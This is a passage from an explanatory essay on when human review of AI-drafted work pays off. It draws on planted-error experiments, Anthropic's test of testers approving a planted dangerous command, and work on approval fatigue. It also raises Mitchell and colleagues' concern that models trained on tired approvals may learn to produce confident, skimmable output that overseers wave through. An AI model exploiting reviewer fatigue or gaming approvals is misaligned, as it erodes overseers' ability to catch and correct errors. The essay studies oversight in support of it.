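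For example, if a one-minute check in the refund inbox catches 60 percent of wrong drafts, κ is about 1.1 minutes. An escaped error costs $19 more than a repaired one, which is equivalent to 38 minutes of an employee's time, so review pays when the error rate is above about 2.9 percent.

- With a 10 percent error rate, the employee should check each draft for about 82 seconds, and about 290 wrong replies a month escape.
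- With a 5 percent error rate, the check should take about 36 seconds, and about 290 still escape.
- With a 2 percent error rate, the employee should not check, and 200 escape.

Halving the error rate from 10 to 5 percent saves the shop about 126 hours of checking a month, but customers notice no difference. To send fewer wrong replies while employees are still checking, the shop would have to make errors easier to find (which lowers κ), make repairs cheaper, or assign a higher cost to wrong replies.

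A full minute also seems too long under this model. At a 5 percent error rate, cutting the check to 36 seconds raises the monthly gain from $700 to about $1,020, even though reviewers catch fewer errors. The exact figure is doubtful, because in the model an employee may spot the error from the first second, whereas a real employee has to read the customer's email first. Lijo found that with other detection curves the simple results no longer hold, and the share of escaped errors changes as the language model improves.

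His result about over-trust is more general, since it holds for any detection curve. An employee who thinks the assistant is better than it is will check for no longer than they should, and usually for less time, so the work looks faster but more errors get through. Suppose the refund assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time and employees believe it is wrong 5 percent of the time. They check for 36 seconds instead of 82, which saves about $3,800 of their time a month. But they miss twice as many wrong replies, which costs about $5,500 more and leaves the shop roughly $1,700 worse off. A manager who looked only at the number of emails each employee handled would see an improvement.

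Trusting the model too little loses less time than trusting it too much. In Lijo's main example, review takes 5 minutes (κ), a repair takes 10 minutes and an error that escapes review loses 10 hours, which gives his threshold of 0.85 percent. An employee who underestimates a high error rate tenfold loses about 33 minutes per task, compared with about 7 minutes for one who overestimates it tenfold.

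### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of this model by having one AI check another's work. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed after the AIs' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't remember them. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a number from another company or one with two digits swapped.

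The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent.

When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32 percent of planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. This fits the model's assumption that the first efforts are the most productive.

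He then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it decide how much to check. It checked more as the rate rose, but 96 percent of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in about three in four reviews. At 5 percent, it checked everything in just over half of them, and from 10 percent upwards it checked everything every time. The reviewer followed Deming's all-or-nothing rule much more closely than it resembled the employee in Lijo's model, though a single lookup would often have been worth making.

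To test over-trust, Lijo gave the reviewer drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent but told it the rate was 3 percent. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked up nothing. A wrong figure survived in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was told the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

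Whenever the model looked up a line that showed the figure was wrong, it corrected the figure, so all the damage came from reviews in which it didn't look up such a line. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the 3 percent figure unverified but checked nothing.

The experiment also produced an unplanned example of review that wasn't worthwhile. Haiku's 140 briefs contained no errors except the planted ones. By the rule of three, that puts Haiku's error rate below about 2.1 percent, well under the 4.5 percent at which a full check would be worthwhile. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long, with no gain in accuracy.

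These results come from 540 sessions with one reviewer model, whose instructions stated its costs. Office workers rarely know what an escaped error costs, and they get bored. Nine lookups always found the error, so nothing escaped when the reviewer checked thoroughly. The experiment therefore couldn't test the most surprising prediction, that escaped errors stay constant as a drafter improves.

### Try, review, redo

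For longer tasks the repair can cost more than the check, because a person who rejects a draft may have to do the whole job again. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on realistic professional work, estimated how much time an expert saves in this case. The expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and starts from scratch if it isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + V + (1 − w) × H

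If an expert reviews one draft from the model and does the task by hand when the draft is unacceptable, the expected time is M + V + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the model takes, V the time to review the draft, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the share of drafts the expert accepts. Across 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and V averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to a human expert's 39 percent of the time, which serves as w. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so an expert with GPT-5 would be 1.12 times as fast as one without it. An expert who kept asking for new drafts until one was acceptable would be 1.39 times as fast. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast, but that figure leaves out the time spent on review and on replacing rejected drafts.

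Trying the model saves time only if the win rate w is higher than (M + V)/H, which is about 28 percent here. This is Deming's rule with the chance of a good draft in place of the chance of a bad part. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5 percent, so trying it would have made experts slower.

Lijo points out that even a perfect model couldn't make this process more than about 3.6 times as fast unless review became faster, because reviewing a draft takes more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand.

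Models have moved much closer to that limit since GPT-5. A later *GDPval* poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) reported that experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a human's about 74 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives figures for several newer models. Putting these rates into the formula, and leaving the times unchanged, produces the following:

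| Model | Share of drafts accepted | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Best model on the poster | 74% | 1.8× | 2.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.2× | 3.0× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× |

Part of the improvement comes from a change of measure, because the 39 percent for GPT-5 counts only wins and the newer figures include ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard reports both. Ties probably belong in the formula, since an expert would have little reason to redo a draft as good as their own. Newer models may also spend longer on a task, but this matters less. If GPT-5.5 took 30 minutes instead of 4.5, an expert who tried it once would still be twice as fast.

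Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks the models released since then on GDPval tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 first. It scores models against each other and not against people, so its scores can't be converted into an acceptance rate.

With GPT-5.5, review takes up more than 60 percent of the expected time. Checking a draft takes 109 minutes, redoing the task takes 404, and 15.1 percent of drafts are unsatisfactory. If review catches all of these, the break-even formula shows that it is worthwhile only when using an unsatisfactory draft would lead to a loss of more than about 1,126 minutes, or 19 hours. With GPT-5 the threshold was just under 10 hours, so reviewing every draft from the better model is justified only at higher stakes.

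Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When graders looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3 percent of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which means that many of the drafts counted as needing a complete redo would have been usable. The calculation also assumes that the expert's own work is always satisfactory.

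### Weak points in the arithmetic

The cost of an error that escapes review is the hardest number to find. Deming wrote that "no one can calculate the cost of a defective item" once it reaches the market. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Michel Baudin's Blog, 2017) calls Deming's rule "logically unimpeachable" but raises the same problem, because most of the cost is damage to the company's reputation.

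A shop can avoid some of this difficulty by solving the formula for the cost of a wrong reply. At a 3 percent error rate and a 60 percent catch rate, review pays if a wrong reply costs more than about $29. The manager then only has to judge whether the true cost is above or below $29, which is easier than putting a number on it.

Rare but expensive errors can still make review worthwhile. Suppose one wrong reply in a thousand discloses a customer's address, and each disclosure costs the shop $10,000. That adds $10 to the average cost of a wrong reply, bringing it to about $30, which is just enough to justify review. An audit of 200 drafts that found six errors would almost certainly include no disclosures, so the shop would have to estimate that risk from what the assistant can access.

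The formula assumes that errors occur independently. When the same error repeats, as with the free postage promise, the first check that finds it is worth thousands of dollars and later checks for it add nothing, so reading a few drafts a day is better than reading all of them or none.

Errors can also cluster by topic, as they do with gift vouchers, where 40 percent of the 500 replies are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, reviewing every draft loses $1,580 a month, while reviewing only the voucher replies gains about $2,030.

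Reviewers can share blind spots with each other or with the model. Two employees who each catch 60 percent of wrong drafts would catch 84 percent together if their misses were independent, but only 60 percent if they missed the same ones. Shared blind spots are a particular problem with AI reviewers. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A second model that misreads a rule the same way the assistant did will approve the draft, and a catch rate measured on other kinds of error won't reflect this. The same problem affects the last column of the GDPval table, because a model that fails a task once may well fail it again.

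The calculation adds up the burden on everyone, but the person who decides how much to check may bear little of it. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One spends 34 minutes finding and fixing them. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. In his account, the faster analyst has only shifted 28 minutes of work to whoever later discovers the errors.

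An employee at the refund shop who has a speed target is in the same position as the faster analyst. Skipping a check saves the employee a minute, but the customer or a colleague who handles complaints has to deal with any error that gets through. The shop has a similar incentive to skip review. If customers bear $12 of the $20 that a wrong reply costs, review pays for the shop only when the error rate is above about 12 percent, instead of 4.4 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, ending review would save the shop $2,900 a month but leave the shop and its customers together $700 worse off.

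A break-even error rate is calculated from the current way of working, which a manager can change. Deming recalled a company whose figures showed that the cheapest way to reach a required level of reliability was to give each inspector only 60 items a day. The company would have struggled to find enough inspectors, so it improved supervision and some of the physical conditions instead. After a trial period, the best workload had tripled.

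The refund shop could try something similar by putting the order record and the relevant rule beside each draft. If that cut the check from a minute to 30 seconds and reviewers still caught 60 percent of wrong drafts, the break-even error rate would fall from 4.4 to 2.2 percent. At the assistant's current error rate of 3 percent, review would go from losing $1,580 a month to gaining $920.

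## Finding out what reviewers catch

The break-even calculations mostly relied on a guess that the refund shop's employees catch 60 percent of wrong drafts. If 3 percent of drafts were wrong, employees would have to catch about 88 percent of those for review to pay for itself. In several published experiments, people checking an AI system's work caught a far smaller share of errors, and there are good reasons to expect that share to fall as the system improves.

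### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects even well-trained people. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's advice did not significantly protect them from following wrong advice.

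Checking doesn't always help, because people can check the wrong thing. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched a language model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. An employee who rereads a refund reply for tone and spelling is running a similarly generic check.

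People sometimes trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult AI systems. The teams passed up correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to a wrong answer in only 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with a correct one. But the teams had their own answers to compare with the AI's. An employee who opens an email and finds a finished reply beside it usually hasn't thought of their own, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

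Errors are also harder to find when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

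Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who seldom see a target start answering too quickly, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct a hasty response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

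These experiments used images rather than refund replies, so their miss rates don't carry over directly. But the conditions are similar. An employee who reads 480 drafts a day sees about 14 wrong ones at a 3 percent error rate and about five at 1 percent.

Adding reviewers helps only if the shop combines their judgments sensibly. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling images missed more than half the targets in one condition, where only 10 percent of the images contained a target. When each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it, a majority vote misses even more. Suppose three employees each independently catch 40 percent of wrong drafts. A majority of them would catch only 35 percent, but at least one of them would catch 78 percent. A shop that pays for extra readers should therefore stop a draft when any one of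 them objects.

Approval fatigue builds up during a working session, and a heavy workload makes it worse. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report from an industry panel that reviewers who can't keep up with AI-generated documents sometimes "let it go".

### Better models and lower catch rates

A better model makes all three problems worse, because employees have more reason to trust the next draft, wrong drafts are rarer, and employees approve more drafts between corrections.

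The most direct test comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had recruiters evaluate job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality, and recorded how long they spent and what information they looked at. According to the abstract, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 resumes each, and those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. The group with the worse AI put in more effort, spent more time and was less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically.

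The table below shows how a falling catch rate could affect the refund shop. The catch rates are invented. As before, a check costs $0.50, a repair costs $1, and a wrong reply that reaches a customer costs $20.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong replies sent per month | Monthly result of reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 400 | +$6,400 |
| 5% | 40% | 300 | −$1,200 |
| 2% | 20% | 160 | −$4,240 |

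Customers still benefit from the better model because they receive fewer wrong replies. But review loses its value sooner than the shop would calculate if it used a fixed catch rate in the formula. At a 5 percent error rate, review would have gained the shop $700 if reviewers had still caught 60 percent of wrong drafts.

Catch rates can fall without employees becoming careless. In Lijo's model, a sensible employee checks for less time as the assistant improves. With the refund shop's costs, cutting the error rate from 10 to 5 percent lowers that employee's catch rate from about 71 to 43 percent and leaves the shop better off. The employee in the model knows the error rate and chooses to spend less time checking. Real employees may not know the error rate, and they may miss errors because their minds have wandered rather than because they chose to check less.

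### One dangerous command per session

The largest recent test of approval fatigue is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that traditionally showed a permission prompt before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of those prompts by default, and published the test as part of its case for the change.

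Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, just over half a percentage point more than the check alone.

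Testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's performance didn't change. An employee who reads one refund draft a minute reaches 50 drafts in under an hour.

Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more revealing. People evidently do push back when a request is worth thinking about, although plans may also deserve rejection more often, or give people more to disagree with. About 62 percent of users have turned the prompts off for a session or told the software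 not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

The 13.6 percent figure has several limitations. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not have harmed their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether a few people were consistently alert or everyone was alert occasionally.

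The drop from 17 to 5 percent has another possible explanation. Anthropic doesn't say whether it showed the dangerous prompt at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things quickly from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it does not report how often the check or the testers refused harmless commands in the experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but a fair comparison would also need the rates of refusing harmless commands.

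The result is more useful to the shop as a warning than as an estimate, because a permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else, while reading drafts is the refund employee's main task. If the shop's employees caught only 13.6 percent of wrong drafts, reviewing drafts would be better than sending them unread only if more than about 19 percent were wrong. At that error rate, it would already be cheaper for employees to write the replies themselves.

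### Drafted replies to patients

The closest equivalent to the refund inbox in published research is the patient portal, where people send written questions to their doctors. Many American hospitals now use language models to draft the replies, and a clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed 18 simulated patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts. Each wrong draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent that they were safe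 to use.

If a refund employee caught one wrong draft in three, review would be worthwhile only at error rates above about 7.9 percent. At the shop's measured rate of 3 percent, it would lose about $3,100 a month. The loss could be larger, because 22 percent of the drafts in the simulation were wrong, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer. On the other hand, doctors may take more care with patients they know than with the invented ones in the simulation.

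Some of the planted errors were omissions, such as leaving out something the patient needed to know. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. AI reviewers are worse at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of AI judge pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. The judges did this 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flaw was something added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. A refund reply that doesn't tell the customer to send back the kettle could easily pass an AI reviewer.

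Evidence from working clinics is a little more encouraging. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final record, so clinicians had kept out 42 percent. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, so errors that reach the record don't always lead to measurable harm.

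Other studies of patient messages measured time and use instead of errors. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. On average, a clinician used 20 percent of the available drafts. Replying took about as long as before, a little over four minutes, but among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, as did work exhaustion scores on a separate measure. The pilot had no comparison group, so part of that improvement might have come from something else.

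*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger design. The researchers randomly assigned 52 physicians in San Diego to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 physicians who received none. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8 percent longer reading before they began a reply. They didn't write significantly faster, and their replies were 17.9 percent longer.

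Later work has mostly found the same. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* and found limited use in real clinics. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) covered 366 studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, 35 of them on AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used, and time savings were inconsistent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4 percent of drafts. The system also produced drafts for the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff needless reading.

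TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations, that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves.

A low rate of use doesn't mean that clinicians are catching errors. A clinician who ignores four drafts in five may dislike the tone or find it quicker to type two sentences. Ignoring drafts still limits the damage, because a wrong draft that nobody uses can't reach a patient. The refund shop would lose that protection if it required its employees to start from the draft every time.

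The hospital results also cast doubt on the shop's figure of one minute per check. If reading the email, checking the draft and comparing it with the order took four minutes, the same as writing a reply, review would not be the cheapest option at any error rate. The shop should time its employees before relying on the break-even formula.

### Whether a person and a model do better together

Review might still be worthwhile if an employee and an assistant together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. With the shop's figures, they often would. Employees writing their own replies get 2 percent wrong, and the assistant gets 3 percent wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the assistant's errors bring the rate down to 1.2 percent. If they catch only a third, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the rate is 2 percent, the same as for employees working alone.

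In practice, combinations of people and AI often do worse than this arithmetic suggests. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarize, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though the analysis found no clear effect in either direction among the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two in making decisions and better in creating content. Adding people usually lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination usually beat both when the people were better.

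People can lower an AI system's performance only by overruling it when it is right. In the refund inbox, that means making correct drafts wrong, which can cancel the benefit of review even if it happens rarely. A refund reply involves both a decision (whether to refund) and content (the wording), so an employee might improve the wording but make the decision worse.

The customer service study *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is closer to the shop's situation. It followed more than 5,000 support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. With the suggestions, agents resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour than without them. The least experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The study did not test the assistant alone, so it can't show whether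 the agents improved on its suggestions.

Newer evidence on language models is thin. A 2026 meta-analysis of people working with them found possible benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found only one randomized trial of open-ended medical diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only two points more than those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

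Results are better for narrow detection tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for radiologists working without it. They also did 44 percent less reading than under the standard practice, in which two radiologists read every scan.

A person seems most likely to help when they know something the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either did alone. They concluded that participants had probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more. The shop's employees would still know some things that a more capable model wouldn't, such as the news about the faulty kettles,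 but these affect only a few of the day's emails.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The evidence so far concerns how people perform on a particular day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that over time, overseeing AI destroys the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must step in for the rare and difficult cases that need the most practice.

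Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in several steps. People who hand work to an agent look for evidence and weigh alternatives less often, so their skills decline. As they move from doing the work to watching it, they also lose track of what is happening. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow the plan it displayed. Finally, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next system on them, the system may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

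The evidence for these steps varies a great deal. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines during a session, but it can't show that anyone lost a skill. The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. After doctors had used AI routinely, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. In a review, Sánchez points out that these figures come from a single study comparing periods before and after routine AI use, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. Sánchez concludes that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

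For language models, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and on what they call initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a model to write essays. They describe the last step, in which careless approvals make the next model worse, as a potential problem. This is plausible given how developers train models, but they don't cite any observed case of the whole cycle.

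They also consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that the user of a search engine evaluates a result, while the user of an agent has to authorize actions partway through a long plan. That answer is good for coding agents but weaker for the refund inbox, because a draft reply is short and complete, and an employee can evaluate it much as they would a search result.

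Bainbridge's point still applies to the shop in one respect, because an employee who has only ever approved drafts may never learn the refund rules well enough to notice when a draft breaks them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. Writing ten replies by hand, at four minutes each instead of one, would take each employee an extra half hour a day. The shop would also learn how often its employees make mistakes on their own, which it needs to know to compare them with the assistant.

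### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A shop can't rely on a published catch rate, because the rate depends on the employees, the errors and the pace of work. The audit found six wrong drafts in a sample of 200, and the shop can get a first estimate by looking up how many of those six its employees corrected. But if they corrected four, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. Finding 50 natural errors would require auditing about 1,700 drafts, which would take roughly 140 hours.

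Planting errors takes much less work. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries", and airports have used them for years. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require software that projects an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real traveler's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

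The shop could run the same kind of test with 50 wrong drafts over a month:

1. Take the errors from real drafts that auditors have marked wrong, and keep the types in proportion. If two thirds of the assistant's errors concern gift vouchers, so should two thirds of the planted ones. Include replies that leave something out.
2. Attach each wrong draft to an email with a matching order record, so that an employee who checks properly can find the error.
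3. Scatter the drafts at random through the month and across every hour of the day.
4. Set the software to hold any planted draft that an employee approves, so that no customer receives it.
5. Count an error as caught only if the employee's final version puts it right. Rewriting the greeting doesn't count.

Employees should know that the shop plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. If each draft with a planted error takes a total of six minutes to prepare and check, 50 such drafts cost $150.

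The number of planted errors determines how precise the answer is. The table gives 95 percent intervals, calculated by the same exact method as for the audit:

| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible catch rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 21–49% |
| 50 | 30 | 45–74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50–70% |
| 200 | 120 | 53–67% |

Fifty errors are often enough to settle the main question. If employees caught 17 of them, the highest plausible catch rate would be 49 percent, far below the 88 percent the shop needs if its error rate is 3 percent. But the error rate is uncertain too. If it were 6.4 percent, the top of the audit's range, a catch rate of 41 percent would be enough, so the shop might want a larger audit before it stopped reviewing every draft.

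To find out whether employees tire, the shop would need more planted errors, perhaps 50 for the first hour of a shift and 50 for the last. It could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. That costs nothing, but an employee who has become quicker would produce the same pattern, and the shop can distinguish that employee from a tired one only by planting errors.

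The shop should avoid planting too many errors. Fifty among 10,000 drafts raise the error rate employees see from 3 to about 3.5 percent, which they will hardly notice. If a fifth of the drafts were wrong, employees would be more alert than usual and the test would overstate their normal catch rate.

That effect can also be useful. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. The students got better at finding these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. But in another experiment with two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared most often in the extra displays. So planting voucher errors would probably do little to help an employee notice a disclosed address.

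Using planted errors this way would be expensive for the shop. The students saw one extra display for every five ordinary ones. At that ratio, an employee would read 96 planted drafts a day, which would cost about $1,000 a month. The benefit is also uncertain, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved detection no more than having two people read each scan.

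A planted-error test must also measure what reviewers do to good drafts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of whether people catch AI errors should also count how often they leave correct output alone, since someone who rewrites everything would otherwise score perfectly. The shop already has thousands of good drafts, so it doesn't need to plant any. An auditor can sample the drafts that employees changed and look for any that were right before and wrong afterwards.

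The test has two weaknesses that better planning can't remove. The shop can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. If nobody has noticed that the postage rule is out of date, no planted draft will contain that mistake, and the measured catch rate will be too high. The test is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and people may change how they work to improve their scores. An employee who expects a penalty for each missed error has reason to rewrite every doubtful draft, or to tell colleagues which ones were planted. The results will be more accurate if the shop reports them for the team as a whole and uses them to decide how much review is worth paying for.

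## Choosing which outputs a person sees and what they are shown

If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, reviewing every draft gains the refund shop $700 a month when employees catch 60 percent of the wrong ones, and nothing when they catch 53 percent. Most of the cost comes from reading correct drafts. The shop may do better by choosing which drafts its employees read and what they see beside each one.

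### What to send to a reviewer

Reviewing every draft provides accountability and context, which the break-even formula leaves out. But it costs $5,000 a month, and reviewers' attention tends to drift when 95 out of 100 drafts are right.

Reading a random sample reduces the cost and the benefit of review by the same proportion. Reading 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts gains $140, a fifth of the gain from reading them all, and 440 of the 500 wrong replies still go out. Sampling is more useful for learning about the drafts and for exposing a mistake that appears in every reply, such as the promise of free postage.

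When an agent takes many small steps, a person can approve only the irreversible ones. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Microsoft researchers studied in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, searches and clicks by itself but asks for consent before an action that it can't undo. In a refund inbox, employees following this rule would check every payment, because payments are hard to recover, but no refusals. This would protect the shop's money but not its customers, so the shop could also have employees review refusals above a certain sum.

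A person can also approve an agent's plan before it starts, which replaces many small decisions with one that may get more attention. Claude Code's users, for example, reject 39 percent of its plans. But a plan can't anticipate every choice. When Magentic-UI couldn't find an aquarium's price for children, it often estimated one, a step no plan had mentioned. The Microsoft researchers also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately. A single refund reply hardly needs a plan, but if the shop wanted an agent to refund everyone who bought a faulty kettle, an employee could usefully check the list of orders and the total first.

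The remaining option is to review only the drafts that look doubtful, which depends on having a good way to identify them.

### Chow's rule

Engineers faced this problem when they built programs to sort inputs into categories, such as letters on a printed page. They designed the program to give no answer when its confidence was low, so a person could handle the case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.K. Chow in 1957. Chow analyzed the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

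The program works out how probable each category is and picks the likeliest, which has probability P. If a wrong answer costs 1 and passing the case to a person costs c, answering costs 1 − P on average. The program should therefore answer when 1 − P is less than c, or equivalently when:

P > 1 − c

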